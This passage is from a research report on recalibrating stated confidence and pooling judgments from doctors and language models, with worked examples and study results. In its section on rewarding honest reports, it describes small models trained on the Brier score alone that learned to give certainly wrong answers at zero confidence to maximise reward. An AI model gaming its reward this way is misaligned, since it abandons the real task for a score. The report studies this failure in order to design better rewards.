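Isotonic regression smooths out some of these jumps by requiring that the curve never falls. Suppose an agent was right on 12 of 20 answers at 70% confidence, 11 of 20 at 80% and 16 of 20 at 90%. The dip in accuracy from 60% to 55% is probably due to chance, so the method merges the first two levels and translates both to 57.5% (23 of 40).

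Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with only two parameters, a and b. It multiplies the log odds of the stated confidence by a and then adds b. Alur and colleagues used it to push forecasts away from 50%, and Yeh and colleagues apply it to the average values of hedging phrases. Temperature scaling sets b to 0, so it can only move reports towards or away from 50%. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists binning, Platt scaling and temperature scaling among the methods for correcting a trained network's confidence.

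The doctor and Model B in the opening example each used only two confidence levels, so a Platt curve can fit each agent's results exactly. The fit gives a = 0.73 and b = −0.49 for the doctor, and a = 1.25 and b = −1.35 for Model B.

| Stated confidence | Doctor's translation | Model B's translation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 30% |
| 80% | 62% | 59% |
| 90% | 75% | 80% |

Neither the doctor nor Model B ever stated 80%, so that row is a guess from the shape of the curve. The doctor's answers are more trustworthy than Model B's at 60% stated confidence, but less trustworthy at 90%.

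Platt scaling can't use reports of 100% directly, because their log odds are infinite. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) replaces 100% with 99.9999% before fitting. The choice of replacement matters, since the doctor's curve would translate 99.9999% as 99.99% but 99% as 94%. Binning is safer for models that state 100% for most of their answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's tests.

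### What a curve cannot repair

A recalibration curve that always rises keeps an agent's answers in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. It therefore can't help the doctor find which of their own diagnoses to doubt, but it can change how those diagnoses rank against Model B's. When an agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the best curve is flat and translates every report to the agent's overall accuracy. About a fifth of the Platt curves that Afrin and Shihab fitted on their main set of models were nearly flat.

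A model that states one value for most of its answers has a similar problem. Binning would translate nearly every report from the original Gemma 3 4B, before Cacioli retrained it, to about 57%. For the retrained model, it would translate the two usual values, 95% and 5%, to 77% and 22%. Those two translations are useful, but they can't distinguish between answers with the same stated value.

The record also has to be long enough. If an agent is right 80% of the time at some level, the standard error after n answers is

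√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

If 80% of 100 answers are correct, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes 400 answers. Suppose one expert's "90%" is right 80% of the time and another's 75%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level would require about 1,100 "90%" reports from each expert.

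A single expert rarely supplies even 100 answers at each confidence level. The 15 Canadian intelligence analysts that Mandel and Barnes studied made about 100 forecasts each on an 11-level scale, or about nine per level, which gives a standard error of 13 percentage points at 80%. One could fit a single curve to a whole profession's forecasts, but colleagues differ too much in overconfidence for it to suit each of them. Platt and temperature scaling need less data because they use every report to estimate the same one or two parameters, but their accuracy depends on how well the assumed curve shape fits. Models can answer thousands of questions, so sample size is a smaller problem for them if someone can mark the answers.

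Marking errors also distort the curve. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's 100 trivia answers wrong. When they checked the 14 by hand, they found that four were right and another was to a question whose answer is disputed. A curve fitted to the automatic marks would have made DeepSeek's confidence look less trustworthy than it was.

### Using a curve on a new task

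A curve fitted on easy questions can mislead on hard ones, even if the agent's reporting habits stay the same. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) shows how curves fitted to real models' probabilities can differ between question sets. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the curves for three of the four models translated every probability to a value too low to justify answering. On the easier TriviaQA, probabilities close to 100% still justified an answer.

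Afrin and Shihab tested how well curves fitted on one task work on another. They asked 13 models to judge whether a small model's answers were right, and to state the probability as a number from 0 to 1. The answers came from eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising, with 40 items for each. The researchers fitted curves on 24 items from one task and applied them to another. They also fitted curves on 16 items from the new task itself. The table shows the results for the eight models in the main test, all of them small.

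| Correction | Fitted on | Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 items from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 items from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

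Small samples can't fully explain why Platt curves fitted on one task did badly on another, because Platt scaling worked better with 16 items from the task being tested than with 24 from a different task.

Temperature scaling helped almost everywhere because these models' raw numbers were so poor that pulling them towards 50% improved them. The best correction in the table reached a Brier score of 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%. Temperature scaling is therefore a safe correction for badly overconfident models, but the translated numbers still carried little information.

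Borrowed curves did more harm to models whose raw numbers were better. For four somewhat larger models, a Platt curve from another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model in the study, a borrowed curve worsened the average score from 0.232 to 0.284, while a curve fitted on 16 items from the new task improved it to 0.180. One model and eight small tasks are too few to establish a trend, and judging another model's answers may differ from rating one's own. But for a reasonably calibrated model, using the raw numbers may be better than borrowing a curve.

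The size of the difference in accuracy between the old task and the new one is a weak predictor of when a curve will fail. Its correlation with the effect of borrowed Platt curves was only 0.25, and 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. A curve can fail even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model states 25% for half of its answers and 75% for the rest, and is perfectly calibrated on the old task. On a new task, the answers at 25% are right 75% of the time and the answers at 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but every translation is 50 points off on the new one.

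No method can guarantee a good translation for a new task without outcomes from that task or further assumptions. Suppose a model states the same confidence for every answer on the task. Its reports could be identical whether 25% or 75% of its answers were right, so any translation must be at least 25 points off in one of those cases.

Changing the form of the questions can also make a curve useless. *Self-Ensemble* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave three small models the same questions with different numbers of options. Average accuracy fell from 90% with two options to 67% with eight. Rewording the request for confidence can change the stated confidence even when the answers stay the same, and a new model version can change both. After any such change, a few dozen newly marked answers from the actual task are probably more useful than a long record from the old set-up.

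### Rewarding honest reports

One can give agents a reason to honestly state their chance of being right, instead of correcting their reports afterwards. For people, this means paying or scoring them by a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report has the best expected score.

The incentive is weak near the honest answer, though. Suppose a forecaster earns £100 × (1 − (c − o)²), where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure and says so earns £99 if right and £19 if wrong, an average of £91. If they say 80%, they earn £96 if right and £36 if wrong, an average of £90. A cautious person may give up £1 on average to get £36 instead of £19 when wrong, and their reports will then look underconfident. Payment also can't make people better at judging what they know.

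Developers can build the score into a model's training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score for models that write their confidence as a number from 0 to N. If the model gives the number i a probability of q_i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

Σ q_i × (y − i/N)²

This is the average Brier score over all the numbers the model might have written. As with the ordinary Brier score, the model scores best by being honest, which here means putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. With a percentage scale and a two-thirds chance of being right, that number is 67.

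Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. The reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

If a model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and the model could get the maximum reward of zero by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

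*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that small models do learn this trick. Trained on the Brier score alone, Qwen2.5 3B got almost no answers right. Adding a reward for right answers doesn't prevent the problem if the Brier term has double weight. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average. When p is below a half, this is negative, so a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence, which earns zero, is better rewarded. With that combined reward, accuracy on the hardest version of a reading task fell to 10%, compared with 21% when the reward depended only on right answers. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another.

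The reward that Damani and colleagues use also trains the model to state confidence that serves users with many different attitudes to risk. Suppose each user acts on an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds the user's own threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gain is cy − c²/2, which is half of R. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over thresholds in this way.

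Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, instead build recalibration into the training data. They sample several answers to each question, measure how often the most common one appears, and convert that share into the accuracy usually observed at that level of agreement. The model then learns to state the converted number. Without the conversion, the trained model's ECE on familiar tasks was about 27 points higher, because the share of a model's answers that agree tends to exceed their accuracy.

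The table shows the ECE, in points, before and after each kind of training. The "New tasks" figures are averages over three to six question sets that the training did not use.

| Study | Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 |
| Li and colleagues | Ministral 8B | 68 → 10 | 38 → 21 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 63 → 42 | 31 → 25 |
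| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 53 → 3 | 40 → 21 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 59 → 6 | 22 → 19 |

Training nearly always helps, but most of these models are still miscalibrated by about 20 points on new tasks. GPT-4.1 mini improved on average but got worse on TruthfulQA, where its ECE rose from 10 to 18 points. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning, also reports better calibration on unfamiliar questions but says they remain a challenge.

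The new skill also does not always transfer to related tasks. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model trained to rate single answers did not get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks together lowered GPT-4.1 mini's ECE on new subjects to about 14 points, so more varied training may help.

Even if every developer used a proper scoring rule, their models might not end up on the same scale. Li and colleagues trained three models with the same rule on the same questions, and the models' errors on that task were 4, 10 and 42 points. Proper rules also differ from one another, since some penalise a report that is 20 points too high less than one that is 20 points too low, and others do the opposite. In the experiments with different reward functions, the trained models tended to err in the direction that their reward function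 penalised less.

### Shared questions and vignettes

When outcomes for the real task are scarce, every agent can answer the same reference questions with known answers. Some methods also use such questions to weight experts. A shared set keeps agents from looking better calibrated merely because they faced different questions. But the same questions can be harder for some agents than others, as the trivia results of Cash and colleagues showed. A curve from a shared set could therefore describe a person on questions they find easy and a model on questions it finds hard. The reference questions must also be new, or a model may have seen the answers in training.

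Survey researchers can link people's scales without any outcomes. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party from power. The respondents then used the same scale to rate people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. One vignette described Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's vignette ratings, the Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese respondents.

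With two vignettes, a simple version of the correction is

position = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

where y is the self-rating and z₁ and z₂ are the same person's ratings of the lower and higher vignettes. For confidence, the vignettes could describe one diagnosis based on weak evidence and another based on strong evidence. Suppose a doctor rates these at 50% and 90%, and their own diagnosis at 80%. A model rates the vignettes at 80% and 96%, and its own diagnosis at 92%. Both have a position of 0.75, so the doctor's 80% and the model's 92% express the same confidence relative to the vignettes.

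This correction would relate one agent's use of the scale to the other's, but it can't measure how often either is right. An agent that consistently overrates the evidence for its own diagnoses will still be overconfident after the correction. The method also fails for a model that states 95% for both vignettes, because the formula then divides by zero.

King and colleagues assume that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, and that people use the scale for themselves as they do for the people described. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with older people in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither held between countries. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, meeting the first assumption can also make the second harder to meet. More detail helps people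 understand a vignette in the same way, but it can make the person described seem less like the respondent, who may then rate that person by a different standard.

Models are likely to break the second assumption too, since they have stated more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Vignettes with known odds would not solve this. If a vignette describes a draw from a bag in which 70 of 100 balls are red, a model can repeat "70%", which is little evidence of how it uses 70% when it rates its own diagnosis.

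## How should a system combine confidence from people and models?

Suppose a doctor and a model each choose between two diagnoses, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone examines the patient. The doctor is 70% confident in A and the model is 95% confident in B. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among patients with the same true diagnosis, the doctor's report tells us nothing about what the model will report. The right way to combine the reports is then to add their log-odds, with opposite signs because they favour different diagnoses:

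log-odds of B = ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.70/0.30) = 2.944 − 0.847 = 2.097

That corresponds to odds of about 8.1 to 1, or an 89% chance of B.

This calculation assumes that both stated confidences are accurate. If the model has been right only 75% of the time when it stated 95%, its odds are 3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The sum becomes ln 3 − 0.847 = 0.251, which gives B only 56%. If the doctor has also been right 80% of the time when stating 70%, the doctor's odds are 4 to 1, and the sum becomes ln 3 − ln 4 = −0.288. The system's diagnosis then changes from B to A, with 57% for A, even though the doctor and the model still state the same confidence.

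### Three simple rules

A system could instead use the answer given with the most confidence, a rule that the psychologist Asher Koriat studied in pairs of people in 2012. Or it could average the probabilities that the doctor and the model give each diagnosis. The table compares these rules with adding log-odds.

| Reports | Most confident | Average | Added log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 70% for A, model 95% for B | B | B, 62.5% | B, 89% |
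| Doctor 70% for A, model 75% for B | B | B, 52.5% | B, 56% |
| Doctor 80% for A, model 75% for B | A | A, 52.5% | A, 57% |

With two agents and two options, these rules always choose the same answer, because they all favour the agent with the higher number. The diagnosis therefore depends on how the reports are translated, whichever rule is used. But the rule can still affect treatment. A hospital that starts treatment only when combined confidence is above 80% would treat the patient in the first row if it added log-odds, but not if it averaged.

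With more agents, the rules can also produce different answers. If a model is 90% confident in B and two doctors are each 80% confident in A, choosing the most confident answer gives B. Averaging puts A at 57%, and adding log-odds puts it at 64%.

The right rule depends on what the reports represent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works this out for several common rules. Averaging is correct when the agents have answered under different assumptions, only one of which holds. For example, a note in the patient's file might have two equally likely readings, with the doctor using one and the model the other. Adding log-odds is correct when both reports are calibrated, start from the same prior probability and rest on independent evidence. If the doctor and the model have seen the same evidence and both state 70%, the combined answer should stay at 70%. Averaging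 the log-odds gives that result, but adding them gives 84%.

Adding log-odds also needs a correction when the options are not equally likely beforehand. If π is the prior probability and o₁ and o₂ are the odds in the two reports, then

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and a model, using separate tests, each estimate a 50% chance that a particular patient has it. Without the correction, the combined estimate is also 50%. But each test raised the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, so together the two tests raise them to 9:1, or a 90% chance.

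When an agent exaggerates its log-odds by a constant factor, Tammet and colleagues divide its log-odds by that factor before adding them to those of other agents. A model that is right 75% of the time when it states 95% confidence exaggerates by a factor of about 2.7, so its log-odds should be scaled down to a little over a third of their stated size. This is the same adjustment as temperature scaling. Finding the factor requires a record of the agent's past answers.

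### Learning how much each member should count

With such a record, a system can learn the weights directly. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, do this with logistic regression. For a question with two options, the combined report is

log-odds of A = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

Here x_H is the person's confidence, positive if they chose A and negative if they chose B, and x_M is the model's confidence, signed the same way. The regression finds the weights β that best predict the right answers to past questions. Each additional person or model adds one term.

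The person and the model don't need to report confidence on a common scale, because the regression weights also convert their ratings to the same units. Suppose β₀ is zero, a doctor's confidence has a weight of 0.02 per point and a model's internal score has a weight of 0.5 per unit. If the doctor chooses A with a confidence of 70 and the model chooses B with a score of 2, the sum is 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, which gives A a 60% chance.

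Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted blurred and distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "knife" and "bear". Most of the classifiers did better than the people when the distortion was heavy. In the other, 171 neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 language models saw two versions of a research summary and had to pick the one whose results had not been altered. The models were somewhat more accurate than the experts.

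In both tasks, adding a person improved every team of one or more machines. In the neuroscience task, pairing a model with an expert also worked better than pairing it with another model. The very small p-values probably overstate the certainty of these results, because the tests seem to compare the accuracy of whole teams, which share members and test cases.

However, none of the models stated its confidence. For the image classifiers, the researchers used the probability assigned to the chosen category. For the language models, they used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. They treated the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence. The study therefore shows how to combine people's stated confidence with a model's internal score, but a model's stated confidence might work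 less well.

The image task gives some reason to expect this. The classifiers' probabilities were mostly near the top of the scale. When the regression ignored everyone's confidence and used only their answers, teams of people and machines did just as well, and teams of machines did better. A language model that states 95% after most answers would give the regression equally little information. In the neuroscience task, where differences in confidence were more informative, ignoring confidence made teams less accurate, and adding an expert no longer always helped.

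Yáñez and colleagues name two conditions for a team to beat its best member. One is calibration, by which they mean only that accuracy rises with confidence. That is closer to what this report calls discrimination. The experts met this condition, according to an earlier version of the paper by Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024). They were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. The other condition is diversity, meaning that members make mistakes on different questions.

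A team that meets both conditions may still gain little if one member is far more skilled than the others. The researchers therefore deliberately chose models that were not the best at the task, and test cases on which the gap between the models and the experts was smaller. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the gains with current models may be smaller.

### Bayesian combinations

The regression is a simpler version of a Bayesian model that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022. That model represents the person's and the machine's confidence in each option as two correlated quantities, both higher on average for the right option. It learns the correlation from data, along with the person's cutoffs between "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. It then uses the reported confidence to calculate the probability that each option is right. In the neuroscience task, the regression was more accurate,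 perhaps because the Bayesian model had to reduce the experts' slider ratings to three levels. The regression also ran in seconds, while Yáñez and colleagues estimated that the Bayesian model would take 12 to 13 days.

Another Bayesian method doesn't need the person's confidence at all. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine a model's probabilities with a person's bare answer. They first count how often the person gives each answer when each option is true. Suppose a doctor says "A" for 80% of patients who have A and for 30% of patients who have B. If the doctor says "A" and the model gives A only 25%, then

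P(A) = (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 47%

In their image experiments, Kerrigan and colleagues could estimate what the method needed from as few as ten labelled examples, so it is practical for a person with a short record. But the method treats the doctor's hesitant "A" exactly like a confident one, and the model's probabilities still have to be calibrated.

### Weighting experts by test questions

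When a panel has many members, one can test them all first. In a method that Roger Cooke developed for human experts, the experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know, and those who give better probabilities get more weight. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, applied a version of it to panels of language models. Each model stated a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. Its score s was the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the right answer, and its weight was

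w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_m)

where the sum runs over all members of the panel. The combined answer is the weighted average of the members' probabilities.

Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Suppose two models each get 80% of two-option questions right, but one always states 80% confidence and the other always states 99%. The calibrated model's average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the overconfident one's is 0.8 × ln 0.99 + 0.2 × ln 0.01 = −0.93. Their weights are 61% and 39%, although they are equally accurate.

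Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions and tested the panels on the rest. One panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4, and another added four models of varying ability to these three. The table shows the share of right answers on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question.

| Method | MMLU, 3 models | MMLU-Pro, 3 models | MMLU, 7 models | MMLU-Pro, 7 models |
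|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.8% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 94.2% | 87.0% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal average | 93.9% | 86.0% | 92.1% | 83.8% |
| Weights from accuracy | 94.1% | 86.5% | 92.7% | 85.3% |
| Cooke-style weights | 94.0% | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.8% |

Cooke-style weights clearly helped when the panel was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, they beat an equal average of the seven models by four points. But they only matched the best single model, so most of the benefit came from reducing the influence of weaker models. Someone who used the seed questions to identify the best model could have relied on it alone and got about as many answers right.

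The panel did make fewer confident mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, 1.8% of its answers were wrong with more than 70% confidence, compared with 3.3% for the best single model. Part of this reduction comes from averaging, which lowers confidence whenever the members disagree. The equal average had the lowest rate of confident mistakes on that benchmark, but also the fewest right answers.

Zheng and Zhang found that weights based on confidence did better on MMLU-Pro than weights based on accuracy. This could be because stated confidence held useful extra information, but it could also be because the logarithmic score separates strong models from weak ones more sharply than accuracy does, which would give the best models more weight.

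The method gives an overconfident member less weight but can't correct its stated confidence, so a 99% still enters the average as 99%. If the panel also included people, the organisers would need enough seed questions to score each person.

### When models make the same mistakes

Cooke-style weights also don't account for whether panel members repeat each other. If one person and three copies of the same model have equal scores, the model gets three quarters of the weight. Different models can come close to being copies. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the neuroscience task, compared which questions were difficult for 15 models and for the human experts. The average correlation was 0.75 between two models and 0.15 between a model and the experts. The lower figure probably understates how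 much people and models have in common, because only about five experts answered each question, and chance differences in their answers weaken the correlation.

Adding log-odds can give badly wrong results when errors are this similar. Suppose three models are each 80% confident in A, and a doctor with independent evidence is 90% confident in B. All are calibrated, and the prior is even. If the models' errors were independent, their combined odds for A would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The doctor's odds for B are 9 to 1, so A would be 88% likely. If the models all rely on the same evidence, their 4 to 1 odds should count only once, and B is 69% likely.

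For cases in between, a simple correction works if the models' log-odds follow normal distributions with equal spread and the same correlation r between each pair:

combined log-odds = (sum of the n log-odds) / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With three models and a correlation of 0.75, we divide by 2.5, so the three reports count as 1.2 independent reports. Their combined odds fall from 64:1 to about 5.3:1, and the doctor's diagnosis becomes the more likely one, at 63%. The correlation Luo and colleagues measured is not exactly the r in this formula, but it is similar enough to show how little a second or third model may add.

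Fitting all the weights together in one regression partly solves this problem, because two models that always agree split the weight that one of them would get alone. Kelly et al. (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, model the correlations explicitly and use them to decide whether another expert's opinion is worth getting.

Agreement between models can still be useful evidence if a system learns how to interpret it. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program to pick the best answer from three small language models. The program could use the models' stated confidence, their token probabilities, the similarity of their answers and many other features. Its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than the best single model's and 8.1 points higher than that of a majority vote. Features measuring agreement between the answers influenced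 its choices most.

### Doctors and models as a collective

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested how much diversity helps in medical diagnosis. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They had more than 40,000 responses from physicians and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

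Each physician or model gave a diagnosis or a ranked list and did not have to state a confidence. A diagnosis in position r earned 1/r points, multiplied by a weight for past accuracy. Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.4 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a model with a weight of 0.5 lists them in the opposite order. Pneumonia gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 points and the blood clot gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, so the blood clot ranks first. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

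Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding one physician still improved every model's results. Each model failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54% of cases, and in roughly a third of those cases an individual physician did list it, usually in first place. Models also agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. A physician and a model seldom made the same mistake, so their points tended to add up on the correct diagnosis and spread out across the wrong ones.

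Zöller and colleagues caution that the platform's editors may prefer instructive cases to routine ones, so the gains in ordinary practice are probably smaller. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones presumably miss fewer diagnoses. But the study shows that including people can improve a collective a lot, even without putting anyone's confidence on a common scale.

### Combining or delegating

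A system can decide for each case whether the person or the model should answer, instead of combining their answers. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare how these two approaches affect calibration in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. For example, suppose a doctor groups patients by whether they have a family history of a disease. The doctor is calibrated for these groups if the doctor's confidence is accurate in each one.

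In one analysis, the system receives the model's full probabilities but only an answer, without a stated confidence, from the person. The best possible combination provably stays calibrated within the groups that the model distinguishes, but in general not within those that the person distinguishes. In a simulation, the combined forecast had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the ECE was 9 points when the person and model had overlapping information and 14 when they had separate information.

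The cause is that the system receives the person's answer without their confidence, so it treats a doctor's "A" at 60% the same as an "A" at 90%. Nalisnick and colleagues left out the person's confidence because people are often poor at stating it. But even a miscalibrated number could add some of the missing information if it still separates the doctor's surer diagnoses from the others.

They also show that the method of Kerrigan and colleagues can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model has extracted everything useful from an X-ray and correctly gives diagnosis A a 75% probability. A doctor who is right 80% of the time looks at the same X-ray and also says "A". The method multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by odds of 4 to 1 and gets 92%, but the doctor has added no information, so the correct probability is still 75%.

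As a result, improving a model's calibration can make the combined forecast worse. Nalisnick and colleagues varied the calibration of an image classifier and combined its output with real people's answers about the same images. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined forecast, possibly because an underconfident classifier offsets the double counting. The best-calibrated classifier did produce the best combination in a test on skin lesions, where the classifier had only the image and a simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Recalibrating each party before pooling is therefore safest when they have different information.

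Delegating avoids these problems because one party's answer is used unchanged, with its original calibration. But the system has to predict who is more likely to be right in each case, which is difficult if the person has information the system lacks. Suppose a doctor is right for 90% of the patients they know well, who make up half of a group, and 60% of the others, while a model is right for 80% of each half. The system has only the doctor's overall accuracy of 75%, not a record of which patients the doctor knows well, so it always uses the model and is right for 80% of patients. If the doctor answered for the patients they know well and the model answered for the rest, the team would be right for 85%.

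Asking for the doctor's confidence first could reveal which patients these are, but the doctor would then have to look at every case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried this with stated confidence from both people and a model. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and three to five people recruited online answered the same question and rated their confidence. The researchers recalibrated both kinds of confidence and tested several rules for choosing between the model's most common answer and the people's.

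On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. The best rule for combining the two reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. The researchers estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, and 69.3% is the highest score among several rules, so the true gain could be zero.

Perfect delegation would have raised accuracy further, to about 78%, because the people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the model's confidence, which was similar for right and wrong answers. On questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, which recalibration can't fix. The people were also not experts, and a doctor or a scientist might have been right on more of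 the questions that the model got wrong.

### How much can a team gain?

Human-AI teams rarely seem to outperform their better member. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a 2024 review of 106 studies in which such teams did worse, on average, than the better member alone. They try to explain this with a theorem that no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better member once the correlation between the members' errors exceeds a threshold.

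There are good reasons to doubt this theorem. Its formula for the threshold holds only when both members are barely better than chance. According to the paper's explanation, highly accurate members need almost uncorrelated errors, but the formula gives accurate members a higher threshold. The formula for the team's accuracy also produces impossible results, such as 75% for two agents who guess at random and whose confidence contains no information.

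Some limits follow from simple counting. A team that always picks one member's answer can't be right when both are wrong. If the members have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two team members are each right 80% of the time, they are both wrong in 4% of cases when their errors are independent and in 16% when the correlation is 0.75. Even a perfect method of choosing between them would therefore be right only 96% of the time with independent errors and 84% with correlated ones. Confidence is rarely that good a guide. If choosing by confidence gives the right answer in 70% of disagreements, the team is right 86.4% of the time with independent errors and 81.6% with correlated ones.

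We can also estimate what the best combination would achieve under the kind of model that Guo and colleagues start from, in which each member's confidence reveals the strength of normally distributed evidence. If d₁ and d₂ are the members' d′ values (how well each tells the two options apart) and r is the correlation between their evidence, the team's value is given by

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

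For two equally good members, d is higher than either member's own value unless the correlation r is exactly 1. The gain from combining them shrinks towards zero as r approaches 1.

In the study by Luo and colleagues, the models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the experts 63.4%. Under the formula, a model and an expert with a correlation of 0.15 would together be right 82.1% of the time, and two such models with a correlation of 0.75 would reach 83.0%. Under these assumptions, an expert who is much less accurate than the model adds less than a second model would, even though the expert's mistakes are more independent. The expert would add nothing if their correlation with the model were 0.38. The experts in the study by Yáñez and colleagues helped more than another model did, probably in part because they were closer to the models in skill.

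Calibration alone is also not enough to make a team safe. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues showing that every fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts from two or more sources, apart from trivial rules, sometimes does worse than the least accurate source. To rule this out, a system needs some information about how the sources' errors are related.

### What each method requires

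The methods differ in how much they demand of stated confidence.

| Method | What it needs from stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Averaging, adding log-odds | Values that match accuracy for every agent |
| Cooke-style weights | The same, although poorly calibrated agents count for less |
| Most confident answer | A higher value from one agent must mean higher accuracy than a lower value from another |
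| Logistic regression | Values that mean the same from case to case for each agent, on any scale |
| Delegating when the model's confidence falls below a learned threshold | Only the order of the model's own reports |
| Pooling ranked lists | Only the order of each agent's own answers |
| Kerrigan and colleagues' method | Nothing from the person, but calibrated probabilities from the model |
| Majority vote | Nothing |

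For a team of people and models, averaging confidence and adding log-odds are the riskiest choices unless someone has first fitted a calibration curve for each agent on similar questions. Logistic regression is a better default when a few hundred past cases with known answers are available, because it fits each agent's weight and the conversion between their confidence scales together. With fewer cases, ranked lists or a plain vote avoid the need for conversion, but they ignore how sure anyone was.

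If a new version of the model states 95% where the old one stated 75%, a regression fitted to the old version will give the new version's answers too much weight, but ranked lists will not change.

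## What happens when people and models see each other's confidence?

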